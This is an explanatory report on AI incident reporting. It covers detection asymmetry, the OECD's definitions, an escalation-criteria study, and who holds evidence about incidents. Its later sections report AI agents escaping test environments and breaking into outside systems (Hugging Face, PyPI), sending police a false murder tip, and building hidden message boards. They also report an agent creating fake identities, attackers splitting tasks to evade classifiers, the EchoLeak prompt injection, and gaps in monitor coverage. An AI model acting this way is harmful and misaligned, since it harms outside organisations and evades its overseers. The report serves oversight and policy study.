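# Detection asymmetry in AI incidents and the case for mandatory reporting

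## What detection asymmetry means and where the idea comes from

Detection asymmetry is a problem in AI oversight in which the people who could recognise a harm cannot see the event that led to it. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model, holds most of the early evidence that an AI system may cause harm, such as logs, safety flags, test results and security alerts. It has weak reasons to report that evidence and often cannot see what happens outside its own systems. Victims, doctors and police could recognise the harm, but they lack access to the evidence. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, while studying when an AI incident calls for a response from more than one country. The problem is also relevant to the wider question of whether the law should require developers to report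 dangerous events before anyone knows that harm has followed.

Theft of a model's weights is the clearest example. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a powerful model from a developer's servers. The developer's security staff see an odd login and a large transfer of data, but nothing after that, because the thief runs the copy on machines that send no logs back. Some months later, ransomware written by the stolen model shuts down a hospital. The hospital's staff see locked files. An investigator may recover the malicious code, but it won't necessarily show that a model wrote it, which model it was, or how the attackers got that model. Neither the developer nor the hospital can connect the theft to the attack.

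A law that requires a report only after harm has occurred may therefore depend on information that nobody has. SB 53, California's law on frontier models (the most capable models of their time), makes the theft of model weights reportable when it "results in death or bodily injury", as worded in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). A developer could know of the theft on the first day and never learn whether it led to a death or injury.

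### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU, California and New York laws they compared define narrower categories but not the general term.

The nearest thing to a standard comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its experts and policymakers deliberated for over 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. The result, published in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, separates actual harm from potential danger:

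- An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.
- An **AI hazard** is an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* words it.

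The stolen weights are a hazard on the day of the theft. Once the thief's copy has helped shut down the hospital, there is an incident, whether or not anyone has worked out the connection. The *hazard stage* is the period after the dangerous event and before harm has occurred or anyone has confirmed it. The definition mentions confirmation because a developer can still be at the hazard stage, as far as it can tell, long after people have started getting hurt.

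A *near miss* is an event that nearly caused harm but didn't because of a safeguard or luck. The OECD counts near misses as hazards. Gomez and colleagues report that the OECD's experts could not reliably tell near misses apart from other events that caused no harm.

In reporting law, a *trigger* is the condition that obliges someone to report. A *harm threshold* is a trigger defined by the kind or amount of resulting harm, such as one death or a billion dollars of damage. California's clause on stolen weights covers something a developer can observe, but also sets a harm threshold, and the developer often cannot observe whether that threshold has been met.

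The AI Incident Database, a large public collection of cases, defines an incident differently, as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. Near misses therefore count, and an allegation is enough, since the editors do not adjudicate every factual claim. In the database's early annotated sample, 41 incidents had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were labelled "unclear/unknown". Harm that has not yet occurred or been detected goes into a separate category, the "issue", which is probably where the stolen weights would start out. The database uses the word "incident" because "accidents" leaves out intended harms and "hazards" is "not event-y", according to the slides of its *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

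Either scheme can work for a library of cases. The OECD's split is more useful for a reporting duty because it makes it clear that a law requiring developers to report incidents, in the OECD's sense, does not apply at the hazard stage.

### The study behind the term

Gomez and her co-authors, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, derived eight criteria from the EU AI Act, SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and incident rules in fields such as public health, nuclear safety and finance. They arranged the criteria as a flowchart.

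An assessor first asks whether AI played a causal part in the event and whether the event is in scope. Then comes a check for three conditions that call for immediate escalation, whatever harm has or has not occurred:

- someone has received expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment;
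- the developer cannot be sure of being able to correct the system or shut it down.

If none of these holds, the assessor looks for a pattern of related incidents and then scores the harm on a five-level scale, where level 4 is enough to escalate. The last three criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible damage with consequences abroad, and near misses that point to weak controls in other companies' systems. A case can end in escalation, an alert that shares information or offers help, or no action.

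The authors then ran ten documented incidents, and invented variants of them, through the flowchart. For each, they asked at which step it would have escalated and what evidence would have been available at the time. Five escalated, two produced alerts and three dropped out.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage, 2025 | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure in several countries |
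| Grok, xAI's chatbot, makes sexualised images of real people, including minors, 2026 | Escalate | Harm in twelve or more jurisdictions |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, 2026 | Alert | Near miss; other platforms may share the flaw |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users, 2025 onwards | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| AI agent publicly defames a programmer who had rejected its code, 2026 | Alert | Could become severe at scale |
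| Alleged ricin plot in India, 2025 | No action | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli military targeting systems, 2024 | No action | Military use, treated as out of scope |
| School shooting in Canada after OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's chats, 2026 | No action | AI not in the causal chain |
| Russian military intelligence's influence campaign, 2024–2026 | Escalate | Severe harm when taken as a cluster |
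| Russian propaganda planted for AI systems to train on, 2024 onwards | Escalate | Severe harm, hard to remove from trained models |

Gomez and colleagues find several faults in the design of reporting rules. One, they argue, is that rules that wait for confirmed harm miss some of the worst cases, because a developer who sees a risk materialise cannot see the harm downstream. They call this gap "detection asymmetry". The May 2026 revision of their paper, titled *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, gives the term one paragraph, as a label for an observation rather than a worked-out theory.

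The tabletop exercise also does not measure how often real incidents would escalate. The same people wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and scored them, and they picked for variety, so the five escalations in ten cases can't be used to estimate that rate. The last case in the table is also part of the one above it. Some of the scoring is inconsistent in the long version of the paper, dated April 2026. The Grok images are given an aggregate severity of 3 in the summary of results but 4 to 5 in the discussion. The scope criterion excludes no domain, yet the military case is ruled out on scope. None of this is a serious fault in a tabletop exercise, but it shows how much judgement went into each outcome.

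None of the ten incidents is a theft of model weights, which is a more awkward gap. According to the study's summary, no incident as it happened met any of the conditions for immediate escalation. One condition was met only in a hypothetical version of the ricin plot in which an AI system helped. The best example of the asymmetry therefore rests on reasoning about what each party could see. The reasoning is good, but the study didn't test it.

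The school shooting is the closest thing to a real example of detection asymmetry. OpenAI closed the user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because it judged that the activity did not meet its bar for credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting. As the idea predicts, the developer had the warning sign but could not see what it would lead to. The flowchart still excluded the case because the chatbot had not caused the attack.

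The idea is slightly older than the term "detection asymmetry". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already observed that developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems and have poor incentives to share some of what they find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended incident reporting partly to reduce the information gap between industry and government. Both treat the developer as the party that knows more. Gomez and her co-authors emphasize what the developer does not know, which changes what a law can reasonably require of it.

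### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the case for a reporting duty runs like this:

1. At the hazard stage, developers hold most of the evidence.
2. Developers have weak reasons to disclose it.
3. Developers cannot see the harm that follows downstream.
4. The people who see the harm cannot see what triggered it.
5. So a duty to report should attach to events that developers can observe.

Everything before the "so" is a claim of fact, and evidence could overturn it. The last line is a recommendation.

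The claim that developers hold most of the evidence would be wrong if outsiders repeatedly caught dangerous events first, using records the developers never had. Some of the ten cases already fit that description. Researchers at the security firm Wiz got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes, and the relevant data belonged to the platform's operator rather than a model developer. Three of the four linked incidents in the Russian campaign left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had to connect them. But Gomez and colleagues found that the most consistent gap across their cases was data that developers keep private, such as interaction logs and internal safety assessments.

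A developer can also hold evidence of an incident without noticing it. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two cases it reported, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), and Anthropic's first scan of its own records missed one of four incidents. So the premise looks fairly strong as a claim about who has the records, but weaker as a claim about who knows what is in them. A law that required developers to report only the incidents they already knew about would give them a reason not to look for others.

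The premise that developers have weak reasons to disclose is harder to test. It would be false if developers with no legal obligation published embarrassing events about as readily as flattering ones, but nobody can count the events that stayed secret. Criminologists have the same problem with unreported crime, which they call the dark figure, and *Deviant Machines* applies the term to AI. Developers do disclose some events. Anthropic detected, stopped and investigated the espionage campaign on its own, then published an account of it. Outside researchers could not independently verify the central claims, so it is unclear how much this example counts against the premise.

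Whether developers can see downstream harm depends a lot on the event. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer can see almost none of it. If the developer runs a chatbot itself, staff can read the conversation but still not know what the user did afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users were losing their grip on reality or on their own judgement, they could measure the potential for harm but could not confirm the harm itself. The premise would fail if developers could regularly follow a flagged event to its outcome, for instance because hospitals, police forces or business customers reported back to them.

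Somebody who sees the harm must recognise it as an AI failure before it can reach a public record, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists that recognition among the filters at which cases drop out. Gomez and colleagues note that over a third of recent incidents have no known developer. That fits the premise that outsiders cannot routinely trace harm to a particular model and event without the developer's records, though a missing name may only mean that no journalist pursued it. Evidence that victims and investigators routinely do trace harm this way would refute the premise. They sometimes can, as with the Grok images, which appeared in public on the platform where the chatbot had made them, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. There was little asymmetry in that case, so a reporting duty designed around asymmetry would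 have added less.

The four factual claims about who can see what are not enough to justify the recommendation. We must also assume that an early report would let somebody act, and that the benefit would outweigh the burden of the false alarms that come with reporting before harm. Gomez and her co-authors partly address this by supporting escalation without confirmed harm only when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. Someone could accept all four claims and still oppose a duty to report, on the grounds that the agency receiving the reports would not know what to do with them. In the case of the stolen weights, the value of early reporting depends on whether a warning on the first day would help other developers look for the same intruder, or help hospitals prepare, before the thief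 uses the copy.

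## Which evidence developers hold and what outsiders can see

Whether developers hold most of the early evidence depends on what records exist, who keeps them and for how long. Suppose someone opens an account with an AI company and spends several days using its model to help break into a firm's network. The model works as an *agent*, meaning it can use tools such as a web browser or a command line as well as answer questions. Nearly every step leaves a record, usually with the company running the model.

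### From a prompt to a possible report

The evidence starts with the full log of the conversation, only part of which the user sees. The log contains the user's prompts, the standing instructions from the developer or deployer (the *system prompt*), any web pages or files the model read, and its answers. It may also contain a *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces while working through a problem.

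According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. How long the evidence lasts therefore depends on whether someone spots a problem early. If no check flags a conversation connected to a break-in, and the firm discovers the break-in three months later, the log has probably been deleted.

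Developers first screen for incidents with automated classifiers, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as layered. Fast classifiers screen every prompt and answer, and slower, more expensive ones examine whatever the fast ones flag. Other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for failures the real-time checks missed. The fast checks have very little context. A request to scan a network looks ordinary, for example, because security staff scan their own networks every day. A later review can connect that request with the ones around it, if the log still exists and somebody has time to read the alert.

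Account records are valuable because they link conversations that look harmless one at a time, and normally only the developer has them. A reviewer who sees a pattern across those conversations can flag the account or close it. But once the account is closed, the developer can no longer see what the user does, and the user can go to another company or download a model instead.

When an incident involves an agent, the evidence is spread more widely. The developer may log that its model opened a browser, while the website, the maker of the tool and the user's machine each hold a different part of the record of what happened next. If another company built the product, that company may also have the logs from the *scaffolding*, the code that passes instructions and results between the model and its tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent log made up of browser snapshots,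 which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

The developer also holds evidence that never appears in a customer's conversation, including internal test results, training records and notes on what changed between versions, and it chooses how much of this to publish. Even with complete records, a developer can't always explain a failure. After an update in April 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined badly. The developer's security team, and perhaps its cloud provider, holds security alerts, such as the unusual login in the stolen weights case. Unless a particular law requires otherwise, each company decides how long to keep all this evidence.

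Before anything reaches a regulator, then, somebody has to connect a flag, an account and an action while the records still exist, and decide that the result is worth reporting. The people who might do that start from very different places:

| Party | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, outputs, reasoning traces, flags and account history for the models it runs; test results; security alerts | What users do afterwards; activity on other companies' models; copies running elsewhere |
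| Deployer | Logs of its own product, tool calls, customer complaints | Training records, the developer's tests, activity in other products |
| Cloud provider | Machine load, failures, access records | The purpose of what its customers run |
| User | Their own conversation, the permissions they granted, the state of their device | System prompts, safety flags, other users' experience |
| Victim | The harm itself | Whether a model was involved, and which one |
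| Public database | News reports and voluntary submissions | Private logs; events that nobody publicised |
| Regulator | Reports and complaints it receives, records it knows to ask for | Events that nobody has reported |

Developers don't seem to have done much to fill the gaps in their own row. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of eleven companies and found that six clearly described a channel for reporting problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way of attributing outputs downstream (NVIDIA's models embed a watermark in what they generate). The companies' internal practice may be better than what they have published.

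### What only the developer can count

Some facts about AI use are available only to a company with access to millions of conversations. The best-known example is in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where OpenAI estimated that in a given week around 0.07 percent of active users and 0.01 percent of messages "indicate possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that 0.07 percent was about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, though the two groups overlap.

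OpenAI called the figure of 560,000 people an initial analysis that might change materially, and did not claim that they all had psychosis or that ChatGPT had caused it. It also warned that small differences in method have a large effect when measuring something so rare. For example, suppose seven of 10,000 users are in crisis. A classifier that catches nine in ten of those seven, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, would produce about six correct flags and ten false ones. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives, but published no error rates for the estimate.

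The 0.07 percent figure can't be used to determine how much harm there was. For that, a researcher would need to know how often the same symptoms appear in similar people who don't use chatbots, and what happened to the flagged users. Doctors might know what happened to their own patients. But no hospital could have produced the figure, because hospital staff see patients in crisis and not their chatbot conversations.

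Anthropic published its method in much more detail. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took their 1.5 million conversations from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. They used Clio, a tool in which language models read the chats and people see only grouped summaries. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, and then described the behaviour so that the researchers could cluster similar cases.

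Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the assistant behaved in a risky way, whereas OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07 percent counted users who showed signs of illness in a week. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

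The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user describing an action based on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of actual distortion of belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and of action in 0.018 percent. They consider both figures probable underestimates, since a person who acts on bad advice may never come back to report it. The study is also likely to have undercounted because its first filter missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, and because privacy restrictions confined it to single transcripts, so a delusion that grew over twenty chats would appear as twenty separate conversations. The check on the ratings was also fairly lenient. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as agreeing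 with "severe".

In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A complaints system would miss users who were pleased with the conversation that misled them.

A 2025 espionage campaign shows what a developer can do with its records when it is looking for an attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company calls GTG-1002, and identifies as Chinese state-sponsored, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. This got them past the early checks, until the sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September.

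At that stage Anthropic had only "suspicious activity" and had to investigate to establish that it was espionage. Over ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified authorities and affected organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume and rate of requests, which reached several operations per second. A target could not have made that estimate. The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so the traces on a victim's network would probably have looked like those of any other intrusion.

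Anthropic said that it could see only the group's use of Claude, not any work the group did with other models. Claude also frequently overstated its results, sometimes claiming to have credentials that did not work. A log could therefore record a theft that never happened, and only the target could confirm whether it had. Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about two months after detection. The account included no network addresses, malware signatures or other technical traces that outside teams could compare with their own logs.

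### What an outside investigator has to work with

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out what an investigator would need to examine an agent incident. This includes activity logs for every component of the system, including reasoning traces and timestamps. The investigator would also need the exact version of the model, its recent changes, and details of each tool, such as what it allowed the agent to do, what state it was in and which errors occurred. In serious cases, the investigator may also need access to the model to rerun the incident under the same conditions.

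EchoLeak shows how little of this becomes public. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would then leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Outside researchers found the flaw, reported it, and Microsoft fixed it. But the public advisories don't reveal why the attack worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults call for different repairs, and without the logs and the reasoning trace nobody outside Microsoft can tell which it was or judge whether the fix is adequate. (A reasoning trace is not conclusive either, because the text a model writes does not always match what actually produced its answer.)

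Public databases can't supply the missing detail, because they get most of their material from the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and their 4,743 attached reports, which were mostly news and trade articles. The database's editors have tried to get more from companies, and since 2023 they have tagged formal responses from developers and deployers, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents have one.

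Few people submit those articles. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that as of May 2024 four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the same database. The Guardian supplied more of the reports than any other outlet. In a similar database called AIAAIC, 424 of 905 incidents came from the United States and only 21 from India. The gap may partly reflect where companies use AI, but it very likely also reflects where journalists are. An event enters these databases when a reporter hears of it and an editor or volunteer passes it on, so the databases are likely to miss incidents known only to a company's security team.

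### Testing the word "most"

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from models that developers run themselves. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights for anyone to download. When someone runs such a model on a private machine, no prompts or outputs go back to the developer, who can see no more of its use than if the weights had been stolen. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that open-weight models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, the owners of the infected machines would have the traces, and the model's developer would have little beyond its own pre-release tests. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should span the whole supply chain through which a model reaches its users.

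OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered approved customers *zero data retention*, under which the company does not store their data by default. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this. Real-time checks may still catch a dangerous request, but afterwards only the customer has a lasting record, if it kept one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* accepts that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggests that developers be strict about who qualifies.

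The Pravda network, which plants Russian propaganda for AI systems to train on, is a harder case for the premise. Gomez and colleagues found that the campaign it belongs to left almost no signal in developers' systems. There is little to detect because the planting happens on the open web, with no suspicious account to flag, and a chatbot that later repeats a false story appears to be answering an ordinary question. A developer whose model trained on those pages may well have copies of them, but the copies would not look like signs of an incident.

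Developers hold most of the early evidence about misuse, failures and intrusions involving models that they run and log themselves. They hold much less when other people run the model, and may have no useful evidence when an incident begins outside any AI system.

Even when the developer has the records, somebody must notice what they show. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, a figure Sidhu and colleagues cite from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The share for Microsoft's other cloud services was 13.7 percent. The paper examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. The paper also notes that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were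 adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. Those monitors also raised more false alarms, at 11.0 percent compared with 3.8 percent for the other services.

The 38.3 percent figure is limited evidence about harm, because the incidents were mostly slow responses and failed deployments, not injuries or crimes. "People" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so the share that outsiders noticed must be smaller. The records also omit incidents that neither a monitor nor a person caught. Still, the study found a weakness that bears directly on harm. Users were often the ones who identified and reported *invalid inference*, the category for bad output from a model. Monitors can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but they have more trouble detecting a wrong answer.

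In these cases, one party noticed the problem and another held the evidence. A customer noticed that something was wrong, and Microsoft's engineers then used the company's logs to find out why. In the EchoLeak case, outsiders found the flaw and Microsoft had the records needed to explain it. Sometimes nobody prompts the developer to look. In the summer of 2026, several developers went back through old records and found agent incidents that they had missed.

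## What the incidents of 2026 show about who noticed what, and when

Those searches followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A wider search turned up a fourth case. By October, Anthropic had also found that Claude had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia and applied for visas on a US government website.

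All of this happened while developers were training or testing their own models, not in products that customers were using. In that setting, developers have the full logs and no customer's privacy to protect, so they should be able to notice dangerous events more reliably there than anywhere else.

Most of the dates below come from the companies, mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The January case comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The dates for the October disclosures come from the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* and from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

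The brackets give the number of days since the event in the "Developer noticed" column, and since the developer noticed in the columns to its right. The figure is a range where an account gives only a month. A dash means the date is missing from these accounts.

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Those affected told | Authorities told | Developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (0) | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 21 July (1) |
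| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (3), two of three reached | – | 30 July (6) |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters another party's system | January | August (182–242) | – | – | 9 September (9–39) |
| Claude sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (9) | Police 7 October (9); White House task force 9 October (11) | 9 October (11) |
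| Claude submits 20 visa applications | – | Late September | By 9 October | White House task force 9 October | 9 October |

In every incident where both delays can be worked out, noticing the event took longer than reporting it. Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic didn't notice the tip for 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days after that. A reporting deadline that ran from the developer's discovery of the event could have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

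### Hugging Face saw an intruder it could not name

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion within about four days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, closed the hole, replaced stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI did not yet know that it was involved.

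Hugging Face could tell from its logs that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. The company suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no safeguards. In both cases, it assumed the attacker wanted to break in. OpenAI later explained that the agents were its own and were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had no way of knowing that this was a test gone wrong, or that the same agents might still be running.

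OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led its staff to suspicious activity on their internal network, which at first they had no reason to link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its breach. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

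Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. He dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. The connection took less than a day to make once the two companies compared records. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the server name, or whether the name would have led it to OpenAI without that conversation.

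In the first public account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This gave OpenAI more credit than the August report supports. The August report shows that the alert of 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned OpenAI's own network.

This incident illustrates detection asymmetry in one respect, because the victim could not trace the harm to its source. But the victim noticed first, and the developer did not know about the attack by its own models before reading about it.

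Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. When its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which a hospital or a small business would probably have struggled to do.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

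OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked an internal service offline. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service down, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. By 11 July, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

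Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the breach, during the hazard stage. It supports the premise that developers hold the early signs, and is better evidence than the stolen weights example, which is hypothetical. It is less clear what a report on that day would have achieved. Nobody knew that Hugging Face would be the target, so OpenAI could not have warned it. The most useful response would have been to stop the tests, which OpenAI could have done without a regulator.

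A report would also have depended on the judgement of the people on call. They did not think the event serious enough to stop a test, so they probably would not have thought it serious enough to tell the government unless the rules had named that kind of event in advance.

Knowledge was also scattered within the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May, or what it meant. They decided to carry on without that information. A reporting duty that begins when a company "becomes aware" of something therefore has to specify whose awareness counts.

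Most of what is public about these warnings comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI is unlikely to have made up such embarrassing admissions, but it is harder for an outsider to judge whether there were other warnings in May and June.

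### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of those runs. In each incident, Claude was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials from a real company's systems and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.

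Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had detected anything. Irregular and Anthropic hadn't noticed either. Outsiders were therefore even worse placed to notice an incident than the usual picture suggests, since the hospital in the stolen weights example at least knows that someone has attacked it.

In two cases, an outsider's routine defences limited the damage. One of the three break-ins began when Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. The false murder tip in Philadelphia went to spam and never reached investigators. But PyPI treated the package as an ordinary malicious upload, and the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic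 AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Spam filters and malware scanners may well be catching other events of this kind without anyone realising it.

Anthropic had the evidence all along in its transcripts, which recorded what Claude did and often its reasoning about whether the target was real. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic accepts that watching the logs in real time, or reviewing them more thoroughly, would have revealed the problem sooner.

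OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. Other developers can learn from a report what to look for, a benefit that has little to do with the victim of the original event. Hugging Face's decision to publish may therefore have mattered beyond its own case, though OpenAI's alert of 19 July would probably have led it to the same credentials anyway.

Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first review missed a separate batch of transcripts, which included the January case. Anthropic found that case in August, at least six months later, after scanning roughly 481 million transcripts. Its July statement that it had found three incidents was accurate, but at least four had occurred by then.

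### When outsiders noticed first

Like Hugging Face, a group called Nightingale Collective noticed an incident before the developer did. On 4 September it reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, which the agents had turned into a message board during a web research task. OpenAI then confirmed that its models were involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The researchers already had a good idea of whose models had written the posts, because the agents had identified themselves as coming from OpenAI. They did not need private logs, because the wiki was public.

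Attribution was less certain in a similar case. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Transluce, an independent AI research lab, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website, presumably by agents linked to OpenAI. OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents interacted in unintended ways with the sites of other US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

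The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed problems because it was running the models itself. In 10 of 122 runs of hacking challenges, agents "took autonomous, unsanctioned action on the live internet", according to the institute, quoted by KRDO. Most of the cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the models internet access on purpose, so these were not escapes. In the worst case, an agent created several fake identities to persuade human reviewers to accept malicious code into a public software project.

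Detecting these incidents seems to have depended less on being the developer than on having the logs and reading them. The institute did not help build either model, but it could see what they did because it had its own records. Nobody looked at Anthropic's records for months, though they were just as good. The premise that developers have most of the early evidence still holds, since they run most of the tests. But a reporting duty that covered only developers would miss what testers like the institute or Irregular find.

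In September OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal, which Geo News calls the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website. Geo News doesn't report when the intrusion happened or who discovered it, so the case doesn't help show who tends to notice incidents first.

### How voluntary the disclosures were

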